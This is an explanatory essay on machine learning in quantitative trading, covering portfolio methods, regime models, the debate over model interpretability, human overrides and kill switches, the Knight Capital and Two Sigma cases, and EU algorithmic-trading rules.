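Clusters can have the same effect when a firm sets a risk limit for each group of shares. If XYZ moves from a group with a limit of €1 million in each share to one with a limit of €500,000, a firm that holds the maximum has to sell half of it. The CFA Institute's brief for practitioners suggests using clusters to select trading signals, which goes further because a rejected signal can't cause any trade.

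The separation holds much better at the clearing bank described in Hansen and Borch's interviews. Its neural network can prompt a phone call, but it cannot place, change or cancel an order.

### Hierarchical risk parity

Hierarchical risk parity sets portfolio weights directly from clusters, without a return forecast. Marcos López de Prado introduced it in 2016 as an alternative to standard optimisation, which can be unstable. *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (Ovalle, Laird and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two assets that have a correlation of 0.99 and volatilities of 0.99 and 1. A tiny error in the estimates can move all the money in the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix with the least risk, from one asset to the other.

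*Beyond De Prado and Cotton* (Wuebben, 2026) works through an example of hierarchical risk parity with four assets, whose volatilities are 20%, 25%, 30% and 15%. The correlation is 0.8 between assets 1 and 2 and between assets 3 and 4, and 0.2 for every other pair.

1. The program turns each correlation ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2). This gives 0.316 within the two pairs and 0.632 between them.
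2. It merges the closest assets first, which produces a tree with 1 and 2 on one branch and 3 and 4 on the other. It then lists the assets so that neighbours in the tree stand next to each other.
3. It estimates the variance of each branch, giving less weight to riskier assets. The results are 0.0434 and 0.0295.
4. It divides the capital in inverse proportion to these variances, so the first branch gets 40.5% and the second 59.5%.
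5. It divides each branch's share between its two assets in the same way.

The final weights are 24.7%, 15.8%, 11.9% and 47.6%. People chose the assets, the distance formula and the rule for merging groups, but nobody has to interpret a cluster before the money is invested.

Ignoring forecasts can hurt a portfolio's performance. Wuebben gives four assets expected returns of 3%, −1%, 2% and −4%. Hierarchical risk parity, which ignores these forecasts, puts almost half the money into the asset with the worst one and has a Sharpe ratio of −0.07. Standard optimisation reaches 0.62, but its positions total five times the capital. Wuebben's own method, which uses both the forecasts and hierarchical risk parity's tree, reaches 0.57 with positions that total the capital. These ratios assume that the forecasts and risk estimates are exactly right, so no investor could count on achieving them.

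The tree can also bring in an instability of its own. Take four shares, A to D, that all have a volatility of 20%. A and B have a correlation of 0.8, C has 0.5 with both of them, and D has 0.2 with both. With single linkage, the weights then depend heavily on the correlation between C and D:

| Correlation of C and D | First split in the tree | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | A, B and C against D | 15.2% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 42.3% |
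| 0.51 | A and B against C and D | 22.8% | 22.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% |

With a year of daily data, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.05, so a change of 0.02 could easily be noise. Yet that change moves 15% of the capital out of D. A minimum-variance portfolio would hold about 41% in D before and after the change.

Tests of the method have produced mixed results. Ovalle and colleagues tried it with seven rules for merging groups. In simulations like López de Prado's, the version with Ward's rule, which keeps the variance within groups low, beat the minimum-variance portfolio in all six set-ups. In other simulations, where assets formed clear groups and differed widely in risk, its volatility was 4.53, against 3.20 for the minimum-variance portfolio, and it traded 2.5 times as much. On returns of 49 American industries from 1970 to 2026, the two portfolios had similar volatility,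 but the Ward version again traded more.

The best merging rule also changed, from Ward's rule in the simulations to median linkage on the industry data. An investor would have had to choose between them in advance.

Ovalle and colleagues proposed the methods that performed best, so they have an interest in these results. They also removed the overall market's movement from the industry returns before the test, which an ordinary fund that only buys shares would not do. But their methods, like hierarchical risk parity, start from clusters, and one of them had 9.1% lower volatility and 37% lower turnover than the minimum-variance portfolio. If the results hold up, they are evidence against hierarchical risk parity but not against using clusters to set weights.

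*Hierarchical Risk Parity for Portfolio Allocation in the Latin American NUAM Market* (2025) compared the method with a portfolio built to maximise the Sharpe ratio. Hierarchical risk parity gave smoother growth, but the Sharpe-maximising portfolio did best overall, returning 14.2% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.43.

It isn't clear how much money investors manage with the method. Wuebben, who works at the asset manager AllianceBernstein, considers it one of the most widely adopted techniques of its kind, but gives no figures.

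### Strategies that switch with the regime

A regime model can also choose which strategy trades. In *Regime-Based Portfolio Allocation Using Hidden Markov Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one strategy sells all its American shares when a hidden Markov model detects stress, and another keeps some of them. In a third, a reinforcement-learning program decides what to hold in each regime and holds more gold under stress. The third strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio and smaller losses than the fixed rules in the last 30% of the data, which the researchers had held back for testing.

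The test assumed that trading was free. Switching from shares to gold means selling one whole portfolio and buying another. If the sale and the purchase each cost 0.05%, a strategy that switches 20 times a year loses 2% of its capital to costs.

Regime models also react late. In the earlier hidden Markov model example, a firm that sells once the probability of the rough regime reaches 80% would act only after the second large price move. If both moves were falls of 3%, the firm would already have lost nearly 6%.

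Designers can make the model switch less often, for example by raising the penalty in a jump model. *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Asset-Specific Regime Forecasts* (2024) uses such a model to allocate money between assets and refits it twice a year on the previous 11 years of data. But a higher penalty makes the model slower to detect a real change. *Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* mentions earlier research in which protection against losses often came with more estimation noise. *Explainable Regime Aware Investing* instead includes trading costs in the calculation that sets the portfolio, because recalculating the portfolio every day can lead to excessive trading.

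Good backtests are weak evidence for these strategies because the data contain few crashes, and avoiding just one can make a strategy look excellent for decades.

A firm can unintentionally hide its use of an unsupervised model. Suppose it uses a jump model, which is unsupervised, to label every past day as calm or turbulent, then trains a supervised model on those labels to predict tomorrow's. A survey would probably count this as supervised learning, even though an unsupervised model produced all the training labels.

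### Language models and other self-supervised models

Self-supervised models are the hardest case, because they have labels, but often for a different task. A language model's developers can measure exactly how often it gets the next word wrong, but they can learn little from this error rate about how well the model's output predicts share prices.

Unsupervised models already contribute to forecasts in the research prototypes that Hua and colleagues surveyed, and at Hygentra one chooses the direction of each trade. Neither case shows how common such uses are in trading with real money.

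A common design has two parts. The language model turns a news item about XYZ into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a supervised regression turns those numbers into a return forecast. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.1, and the regression has learned this formula:

expected return = 0.20% × first number − 0.10% × second number

The forecast is 0.16% − 0.01% = 0.15%, so the system buys. Then the supplier releases a new version of the language model, which stores the same information in the opposite order, as 0.1 and 0.8. The forecast becomes 0.02% − 0.08% = −0.06%, and the system sells, although the news, the regression and the trading rule are unchanged. The new version might well be better at predicting words. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so nobody would spot the problem by reading them.

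The supervised regression offers some protection, since the firm can measure its forecast errors and retrain it whenever the language model changes. Measuring errors on past data is less reliable, though. A language model trained on text written up to 2025 may have learned which companies did well in 2023, and a backtest on 2023 would then look too good.

With models for time series, the distinction can disappear. Developers may train such a model to predict the next value in many series, such as electricity use, temperatures and prices. If a firm then uses it to forecast the price of XYZ, the forecast is the same task as the self-supervised training. The firm can check each prediction against the actual price, so the lack of an error rate is no longer a reason to keep the model away from trading.

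### What would make the separation real?

A firm that wants an unsupervised model only to support decisions has to limit what the model's output can change. The simplest way is to bound the output. If the firm keeps the volatility estimate between 1.5% and 3%, the position in the example without trading costs can vary only between 178% and 44% of capital. Capping the position at 100% of capital would stop the system from borrowing to buy more, but a false alarm could still make it sell.

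The firm also needs to know how much the model affects trades. It could replay a month of decisions twice, once with the regime model and once with constant volatility, and count the trades that differ in timing, direction or size. If a third of them differ, the model is influencing decisions, regardless of how it is documented. The firm could then refit the model with a few days left out or with different starting points, and check whether the positions stay roughly the same.

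Simonian recommends the adjusted Rand index for comparing two sets of clusters. The index is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. For the two trees for shares A to D, each cut at its first split, it is exactly 0. *A proposal of a methodological framework with experimental guidelines* (2015) sets out a broader way to test the stability of clusters in financial data. The replay is still the more important test, because a large change in the clusters may barely affect the positions, while moving one share to another cluster can matter a lot if the firm holds a great deal of it.

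Finally, the firm needs a simpler input to use when the model fails or its output goes out of bounds, and the people in charge should be able to see when the switch happens. *Information Flow and Market Risk* similarly keeps diagnostics for each regime model and doesn't silently replace a failed fit with simpler labels. The firm might also want to refit the model only when recent returns stop matching it, a rule that *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* suggests but leaves for a later experiment.

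People have to choose the fallback carefully, because the model is most likely to fail when market conditions are unusual. Suppose volatility has jumped to 4% and the fallback is the average of a calm year, 1%. The formula then gives a position 16 times as large as it should be. Using the higher of last year's and last week's volatility would avoid this, though the firm would sometimes hold less than it should after a brief spike.

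## Must people understand a model before they let it trade?

A firm can limit and measure a model's influence on its trades without knowing why the model produces a particular output. Some managers consider this enough, but others refuse to commit money until someone explains the model's output, whether or not the model is supervised. Most of the evidence about this disagreement comes from what people in the industry told researchers and journalists between 2017 and 2026.

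### The case for asking first

A quant (a specialist who builds mathematical trading models) at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about the best model the fund's developers had ever built. It had done well in backtests over ten years, but senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. Since the fund never traded the model, nobody knows whether it would have made money.

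Hansen and Borch, citing press reports, add that the asset managers Man Group and BlackRock shelved machine-learning models they found too opaque to explain. Man Group did not reject machine learning altogether. In IBTimes UK's *Hedge fund firm Man AHL cuts through the noise around machine learning*, Ledford of Man AHL, the group's quantitative arm, welcomes research on making such systems interpretable. He says people must be able to understand what the algorithms are learning and describe it in words that give others some feeling for it.

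The managers' main fear is that a model will start to go wrong and nobody will understand what is happening. A quant at an American hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that people with mathematical training share this unease. The quant had once priced derivatives so complicated that their behaviour in different markets was hard to predict. The quant thought linear regressions would always be used because people can understand them, whereas "you cannot keep track" of a neural network with ten or more layers.

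Hansen and Borch call this problem "critical model uncertainty", the inability to explain how and why a model reaches its predictions. A model can reduce a firm's uncertainty about tomorrow's price even when the firm can't explain how the model predicted it.

The quants who use Ockham's razor to limit complexity want a "feel" for a model, according to Kristian Bondo Hansen's summary of *The Virtue of Simplicity*. They need to grasp its basic logic and interpret its output, but they don't ask for a complete explanation. The regression for XYZ easily meets this standard, since it predicts that the price will rise when buyers outnumber sellers. A large network could meet it too, if its developers can say roughly what drives its output. Simplicity has a commercial drawback, though. A former portfolio manager told Hansen and Borch that a model should be complex enough that competitors can't easily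 copy it.

Martin Lueck, who co-founded the hedge funds AHL and Aspect Capital, takes a stricter view. In a 2026 Financial Times interview, *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, he says he won't put his name or his company's reputation on positions if he has "no idea" why the system took them. In 1995 he left Man Group, which by then owned AHL, partly because he wanted to tell investors more about what drove the models. He is happy for language models to organise data and run tests, but he wants researchers to think about what they are researching instead of handing a model data and asking it to find relationships.

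### The case for accuracy

Voleon's Jon McAuliffe makes the opposing argument in his 2023 interview with Masters in Business. He traces the firm's approach to "Two Cultures", a paper by the statistician Leo Breiman from around 2000. Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns inputs, such as the characteristics of a share, into an output, such as its next price change. In one culture, researchers build a theory of how the box works and use data only to set a few parameters. In the other, they try to reproduce the box's output without explaining how it works, and judge success only by accuracy.

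A researcher from the theory culture might reason that investors react slowly to good news about XYZ, then use past prices to measure the delay. A researcher from the accuracy culture would give a model hundreds of features and keep whatever predicts the price. Breiman thought 98% of statistics belonged to the theory culture. McAuliffe guesses finance is now split about evenly.

Breiman gave the name "Occam's dilemma" to the problem that the simplest prediction method is usually not the most accurate. McAuliffe says he would choose a simple model if it were just as good, but investors earn returns from accurate predictions, not from explanations of how they were made. He points out that nobody complains about being unable to understand GPT-3, an early large language model, because its results are astounding. That comparison is too favourable to trading models, because anyone can judge a paragraph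 of text in a minute, while it can take years to tell a good share forecast from a lucky one.

Dario Villani, who runs the New York hedge fund Duality Group, also puts prediction first. In *Dario Villani on managing a hedge fund with machine learning*, a Risk.net podcast, he argues that machine learning beats any traditional model at capturing the structure of complex systems such as markets. Risk.net describes his views on interpretability and overfitting as "against-the-tide", which suggests most of his peers still wanted explanations.

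Cliff Asness, the founder of the American asset manager AQR, changed his mind about machine learning, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). Seven years earlier he had doubted that it would make much difference at the firm, but by 2025 it powered about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund. In the same year, the Financial Times reports, he admitted that AQR was using patterns its researchers sometimes could not explain.

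Most of the high-frequency firms that the AFM studied in 2022 were "not much concerned" about explaining their models. They argued that people should judge a trading algorithm by its orders, trades and cancellations, regardless of how it arrives at them. They thought that watching this output was sufficient, which isn't quite the same as being willing to sacrifice explanations for performance.

These firms trade with their own money, but hedge funds have to keep their investors. Asness expected that AQR's unexplained patterns would be harder to defend to investors in a bad period. Suppose an investor thinks there is an 80% chance that a fund's model has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, and a 20% chance that it is worthless. If returns follow a normal distribution, a good model loses money in about 16% of years and a worthless one in half of them. By Bayes' rule, one losing year cuts the investor's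 confidence from 80% to 56%, and a second cuts it to 29%. If a persuasive explanation had raised that confidence to 95% at the start, it would still be 66% after two losing years.

A manager therefore has a commercial reason to want an explanation, but a false explanation will keep investors just as patient if they believe it.

### Does understanding reveal overfitting?

Hansen and Borch argue that people who don't know how a model extracts patterns will find it harder to tell whether it has fitted noise. But people can run the usual check, a test on held-out data, without understanding the model.

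Understanding a model is more useful for catching mistakes that affect both the training data and the held-out data, such as a database that lists XYZ's annual profit under a date before the company published it. The model then does well on both sets of data. Someone who learns that its January trades depend heavily on the latest annual profit could ask whether that figure had been published by then.

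Inventing an explanation after a model finds a pattern offers little protection. For *The end of theory?*, Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) interviewed 22 people across finance and observed industry events. One interviewee said that professionals make up stories to make inexplicable correlations seem more intuitive. Someone could explain a model that buys shares that have just risen by saying that investors react slowly to news, and a model that sells them by saying that investors overreact.

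Lueck's demand for a hypothesis is harder to meet in this way if researchers have to state the hypothesis before they see the results. The demand also reduces the number of patterns they can try, which makes it less likely that one of them looks good by luck.

Some researchers dispute that simple models are safer. Bryan Kelly, AQR's head of machine learning, has long promoted more complex models, while older quants worry more about overfitting, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AQR's Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His Job* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025) describes a backlash from traders and academics against an AQR study in favour of more complex models. In a longer version of that story, Kelly mainly argues that traditional models are so simple that they miss real patterns, while sufficiently complex ones learn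 not to overfit too much.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model learns from a single past day, when the return was 1% purely by chance, and each feature is randomly +1 or −1. With one feature, the model fits that day perfectly with a coefficient of 1% or −1%. It then predicts a move of 1%, up or down, every day.

With 100 features, many sets of coefficients fit the day perfectly. If the training method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, each coefficient is 0.01% or −0.01%. On later days their contributions mostly cancel out, so the typical prediction is about 0.1%. The larger model has memorised the noise just as completely as the smaller one, but its bets are typically a tenth the size.

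But the method would also dilute a genuine pattern in any one feature. More complexity therefore helps only if the useful information is spread over many features, or if there is enough data to pick out the few that matter.

AQR says that complex models improved the performance of its share-selection portfolios by 50% to 100% compared with a simple linear approach. AQR has raised money for machine-learning strategies, so it has an interest in this result. If the result holds up, a fund that insists on simple models gives up a lot of performance for the reassurance they provide.

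### Does understanding help in a crisis?

Lueck considers understanding especially important when markets are under stress, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading*. A simple formula makes a model's behaviour easier to predict. The regression for XYZ multiplies the past hour's price change by 0.25. If the price falls 10% in an hour and buying and selling are balanced, the regression will forecast a further fall of 2.5%. Even if the training data never contained such a large move, anyone who can read the formula can work out this forecast beforehand and cap it.

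With a neural network, the firm has to feed in a 10% fall and see what comes out. It then has to repeat this while varying other inputs, such as volume and volatility, because the output may change abruptly. The AFM thinks it could be impossible to know how a complex algorithm will trade without observing its output, and that firms may therefore need extensive scenario tests. But firms can't test every combination of inputs. Even if each feature could only be high or low, 20 features would give about a million combinations, and 1,000 features would give a 302-digit number of them.

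Someone could understand the regression perfectly and still not know whether its forecast is right. XYZ might fall further or rebound, depending on why people are selling. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which came up in McAuliffe's interview, had Nobel laureates among its partners and traded on theories they could state clearly. It collapsed in 1998 after borrowing heavily to build enormous positions in assets that were hard to sell. McAuliffe's lesson is that firms fail because of something they didn't think of, and a manager who understands a model thoroughly can still overlook such a danger.

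*Quants warn over flaws in machine learning predictions* reports on a Risk.net debate in London, where opponents of machine learning argued that a change in interest rates or inflation can make machine-learning strategies break down rapidly, while people could adapt quickly. This could favour human intervention even when people understand the model, because a linear regression trained on years of low inflation has the same weakness.

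The performance of AI-run funds doesn't settle the question either. DAS INVESTMENT's *KI-Fonds* reports on a study by the rating company Scope, which counted 39 such funds. Just over 57% had smaller maximum losses than their competitors, but only about one in three outperformed its peer group over five years. Even if all 39 had a long enough record, 57% would be about 22 funds, and luck could easily produce that many. Cash holdings could also explain the results, because a fund that holds more cash tends to lose less in a crash and earn less in a boom. Scope did not separate models that their managers could explain from those they couldn't.

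### Can tests replace understanding?

Whether people must understand a model before they let it trade depends heavily on how fast its strategy produces evidence. By the usual rule of thumb, it takes (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years to distinguish a strategy's results from luck. That is four years for a fund with a ratio of 1, and 0.04 years, or about ten trading days, for a high-frequency strategy with a ratio of 10.

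This gives the firms in the AFM's study a much better reason to rely on output than a fund that holds shares for months has. But ten ordinary days can show only that a strategy makes money in normal conditions, not how it would perform in a crisis.

At the Risk.net debate, a speaker named Jessop said that a computer can play the board game Go against itself any number of times, but "you have one sample" of market history. *Quants warn over flaws in machine learning predictions* also quotes Tony Guida, then a portfolio manager at the pension investor RPMI Railpen, who replied in effect that investors earn money from predictions. Both are right, but a fund needs a reliable test to know whether its predictor is good, and Jessop's objection is that such tests are scarce.

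The refused model's ten good years are therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many alternatives its developers tried. If a team tests 1,000 worthless and unrelated models on the same ten years, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1 by luck. If the team built a single model and tested it once, a ratio of 1 would be fairly strong evidence that the model works.

Language models make the problem worse. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites research in which trading strategies based on these models performed worse by 50% or more on data the models could not have seen. The commentary argues that the models had absorbed years of after-the-fact accounts of why shares moved. The models can also explain a trade fluently, so a manager who insists on an explanation would get one, but it could be repeating what journalists wrote at the time.

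### How reliable are explanations of a trained model?

Developers can also build a complex model first and try to explain it later. Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied a trading firm that was trying to explain its deep neural network's predictions. They found that this work involved both "anthropomorphic" interaction, in which people treat a machine as if it were human, and "technomorphic" interaction, in which people treat humans as if they were machines. Borch and Min compare the relationship between people and the system to companionship between species.

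The comparison helps because a dog's owner can often predict what the dog will do without knowing how its brain works. Traders might get to know a network the same way, which would be close to the "feel" that Hansen's quants want. But familiarity comes from situations people have seen, so it is least useful in a crisis unlike any of them. The study also covers only one firm and doesn't show whether its staff's explanations were correct.

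Other firms use software for this. One popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the features by adding them to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the prediction. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for similar cases.

Several of the people Svetlova and Arnoldi interviewed said that methods for identifying the factors behind a prediction had solved their problem with explainability. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree, because these methods don't show why the factors matter. One interviewee gave the example of a credit model that rejects an applicant and lists "length of employment" as a reason. The applicant can't tell whether they were rejected for being in the job too long or not long enough.

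SHAP normally shows whether a factor raised or lowered a particular prediction, so the example is partly a complaint about how lenders present the result. But the method also has subtler problems. Suppose a model predicts that XYZ will rise by 0.10% if imbalance is high and volatility is low, and predicts no change otherwise. When both conditions hold, SHAP gives each feature a contribution of 0.05%. A trader might conclude that the model would still predict a 0.05% rise if volatility were high, but it would predict no change.

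Similar features can also make explanations misleading. The AFM's firms might measure order-book imbalance over both the last ten and the last twenty microseconds. If the two measurements are nearly always equal, a model could rely on either and make practically the same predictions. A common version of SHAP gives all the credit to whichever one the model uses, so the explanation could change after a refit while the trades stay the same. A trader could then think the model had stopped using imbalance when it had only switched to the other measurement.

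Svetlova and Arnoldi's evidence comes from interviews, and they did not test how often explanation methods go wrong on trading models. A firm could test this by training a model on artificial prices with a known cause and checking whether the method finds that cause. A method that passes could still explain real prices incorrectly, since nobody knows their causes for certain.

### Approval without reasons

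A manager who approves a model because of its test results is relying mostly on the quality of the testing. Hansen and Borch cite the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who observed that people who receive conclusions instead of the underlying evidence can do little to check them, so they have to trust whoever did the work. If the British fund's managers had accepted the unexplained model, they would have had to trust that its developers had used clean data, estimated trading costs fairly and counted every failed attempt.

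Managers can make this kind of approval more rigorous. They could ask someone outside the team to choose the test period and keep the data. Before the test, they could write down which results would lead them to refuse the model. They could also start with a small amount of money, though they would need years to tell whether a slow strategy works.

In practice the checks can be much looser. At a London conference in 2018, Hansen heard a risk specialist from a Dutch clearing bank present a model for detecting anomalies that was nearly ready for use. Someone asked why the team had run only a limited number of tests. "Because it works," the specialist answered. "And I have deadlines too!" A mistake would probably have cost less money than in a model that trades, but trading desks also have deadlines.

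Approval can also discourage other people from asking questions. A developer of AI trading software told Svetlova and Arnoldi, somewhat sarcastically, that if such products complied with regulations, traders would have an excuse to rely on them heavily. The people who could supply a reason may also not be involved. At one investment bank, the AI developers worked in a different unit from the quants who knew financial theory, and neither group knew much about the other's models.

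Many financial firms only partly understand the AI they use. Svetlova and Arnoldi cite the Bank of England's 2024 survey, in which 46% of firms said they had a partial understanding and 34% claimed a complete one. These figures are self-reported, and firms that buy their software may mean something different by "understanding" than firms that build it.

Having a reason to expect a model to work also gives the approver something to check later. If a manager approved the XYZ model because buying pressure tends to raise the price, and a refitted version starts to sell when buying pressure rises, the manager can question it the same day. A manager who approved it only for its Sharpe ratio would see nothing wrong until the new version did badly in tests or lost money.

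## When do people step in while a system is trading, and what does the law require?

At Voleon, the trading software handles every step from data to orders. Staff watch it throughout the day on "screens full of instrumentation and telemetry" and act only if there is a problem, Jon McAuliffe told Masters in Business in 2023. He did not say how often that happens or what counts as a problem.

A heavy loss may come from a broken system or from bad luck, and it can be hard to tell which. Suppose a fund's risk model estimates daily volatility at 1%, and the fund loses 6% in a day. If returns follow a normal distribution and the estimate is right, a loss that large should happen about once in four million years, but if the true volatility is 2%, it should happen about once every three years. McAuliffe says that people who think they have seen a "six sigma" event (a result six standard deviations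 from the average) have underestimated sigma. Staff should still check the system after such a loss, but they may find nothing wrong except the risk estimate.

### From watching to switching off

Staff who decide to act have several options. The table uses the earlier example, in which the firm holds €1 million of XYZ.

| Step | Example | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Staff see a loss on XYZ | Everything |
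| Cutting risk | They halve every position, leaving €500,000 of XYZ | The forecasts and the direction of trades |
| Changing a parameter | They double the risk aversion λ, so the target for XYZ falls to €600,000 | Trading, with the new setting |
| Overriding a position | They sell all the XYZ shares | Trading in everything else |
| Using the kill switch | They cancel open orders and block new ones | The positions the firm already holds |

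The system can reverse a trader's override. If a trader sells all the XYZ shares but the forecast stays the same, the system will still calculate a target of €1 million and buy the shares back. To prevent this, the trader also has to ban the system from buying XYZ, and someone has to decide when to lift the ban. Doubling λ instead affects every share in the portfolio and lasts until someone changes it back.

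A kill switch can leave a firm exposed to losses if it stops a system partway through a set of trades. Suppose a system buys €1 million of XYZ and sells short €1 million of its competitor ABC, meaning it sells borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. If both shares drop by 5%, the loss on XYZ and the gain on ABC cancel out. If someone uses the kill switch after the system has bought XYZ but before it has sold ABC, the same drop costs the firm €50,000. The firm therefore needs people who can close or hedge positions by hand once the system has stopped.

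Firms can also stop only part of a system. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes alerts that lead a firm to stop using an algorithm for one instrument, market or client, or altogether. The firm may also cancel orders or withdraw from the market.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a program for about 45 minutes, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. The fault, which did not involve machine learning, was in SMARS, an ordinary execution algorithm that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

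The best account of people stepping in while a system is trading is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. But enforcement cases cover firms where something went wrong, so they can't show how often people intervene successfully.

The fault originated in an old SMARS function called Power Peg. A counter stopped the function from sending small orders once they had filled the customer's original order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

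In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its servers. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The new code also reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, so orders carrying that flag would start the old function on the eighth server. The events of 1 August then unfolded as follows:

- **From 8:01 a.m.** An internal system sent staff emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". There were 97 of them before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.
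- **At the open, 9:30 a.m.** Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. The eighth server was sending orders continuously, without counting how many shares it had already traded.
- **During the next 45 minutes.** Technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.
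- **By the time the orders stopped.** SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion.

Knight's loss averaged just over $10 million a minute, but the total also depended on the prices at which it closed its positions. The growth of those positions is a better measure of the speed. They reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second.

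Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace of trading, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second, too fast for a person to enforce it. Someone who disconnected SMARS after five minutes would still have prevented roughly eight-ninths of the trading.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. It also lagged during busy trading. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

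Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to find the fault first. Their first repair made the problem worse. Disconnecting SMARS would have required much less knowledge than repairing it, since staff needed only to see that the positions were far above the limit.

An automatic check would have been even faster. Knight checked customers' orders before they entered SMARS, but did not compare them with the orders that came out. For an order to buy 1,000 shares, a program could have blocked any shares beyond that number before anyone found out why SMARS was sending more. Knight already had automatic controls to shut down certain strategies of one trading group if those strategies lost more than their limits allowed.

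The firm had also had a warning after a disaster-recovery test in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly review its protection against erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced in October 2013 that the firm would pay $12 million over the 2012 incident.

Some failures of learned components would be harder to catch than Knight's. Knight's error was easy to define, because SMARS should never have traded more shares than the customer ordered. If the XYZ model starts to forecast badly, though, its orders may still look normal in size and number. Position and loss limits would restrict the damage, but someone would still have to work out whether the model had stopped working or was having an ordinary bad month.

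### Two Sigma and changes to live models

People who can change a running system can also cause losses. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced a settlement with Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, over weaknesses in its investment models. Employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019, but the SEC found that the firm had not reasonably addressed them. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules.

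An employee at Two Sigma made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Some clients earned less as a result, and others earned more. Two Sigma had no effective control to stop people who could open a model's settings from changing how it traded clients' money without permission.

The XYZ model shows how such a change could go unnoticed. Suppose the price has been flat for an hour and the order-flow imbalance is 0.5. The model multiplies the imbalance by 0.10% and forecasts a rise of 0.05%, which leaves 0.01% after costs and gives a target of €200,000. If an employee changes the coefficient to 0.20%, the forecast after costs rises to 0.06% and the target reaches the €1 million limit, five times the original target. Each order is still within the firm's limits, so automatic order checks would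 not block any, and nobody would have an obvious reason to use the kill switch.

The firm could require a second person to approve any change to a live model. Software could also compare the settings in use with the approved ones every day and report any difference. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation at Knight could have revealed the missed server.

But requiring two people for every action would be dangerous during an incident like Knight's. A firm could let one person stop trading or reduce positions immediately, and require two people to restart the system, raise a limit or edit a model. A hasty reduction can still leave a position without its hedge, but an employee acting alone could no longer make the system take more risk.

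### Do overrides improve returns?

Firms rarely publish the records needed to tell whether overrides improve returns. Those records would have to show what the fund earned after each override and what it would have earned if nobody had intervened. The second figure has to come from simulating the original system's trades. The simulation should include trading costs, since an override usually adds trades.

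Even with good records, a firm would need many overrides to reach a conclusion. Suppose that overriding a position improves its return by 0.2 percentage points on average, but the effect of a single override has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb, the firm would need

(2 × 2 / 0.2)² = 400

independent overrides to distinguish the benefit from luck. At 20 overrides a year, that would take 20 years. If staff cut 50 positions during one crash, they haven't made 50 independent decisions, because all the positions may recover together.

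A few famous episodes can therefore mislead. In August 2007, many quantitative share funds lost heavily over several days as they sold similar holdings, and prices then rebounded. Suppose a fund loses 10% in three days. The table shows its total return, before trading costs, if staff then leave its positions alone or halve them.

| Fourth day | Staff do nothing | Staff halve positions |
|---|---|---|
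| Positions gain 8% | −2.8% | −6.4% |
| Positions lose another 8% | −17.2% | −13.6% |

The same decision costs the fund 3.6 percentage points in one case and saves it 3.6 in the other. Staff who saw only the first three days could not have known which case they were in.

Whether an override helps depends partly on when staff end it. In March 2020, share prices collapsed as the pandemic spread, then began to recover rapidly later that month. A manager who sold early could have avoided much of the fall but, by waiting until summer to buy back, still have done worse than the system would have done without intervention.

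A fund may also have good reason to override its model to reduce risk, even if doing so lowers its average return. If it has borrowed heavily, its lenders may force it to sell before prices recover. Comparing average returns would make such overrides look like mistakes, even if one of them had kept the fund in business.

### What European law requires

The main EU law on algorithmic trading is MiFID II, which regulates investment firms and markets. According to the AFM's online overview, *Algorithmic trading*, the law aims to limit operational risks through rules on firms' internal controls. Article 17 sets out the general duties, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, contains the details. Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

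Before a firm lets the XYZ program trade, it must test the program in a separate environment. The tests must address whether the program could behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and whether it would keep working in a stressed market. The firm must also be able to switch the program off. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must set limits in advance on the number of instruments; the price, value and number of orders; the positions; and the number of trading venues.

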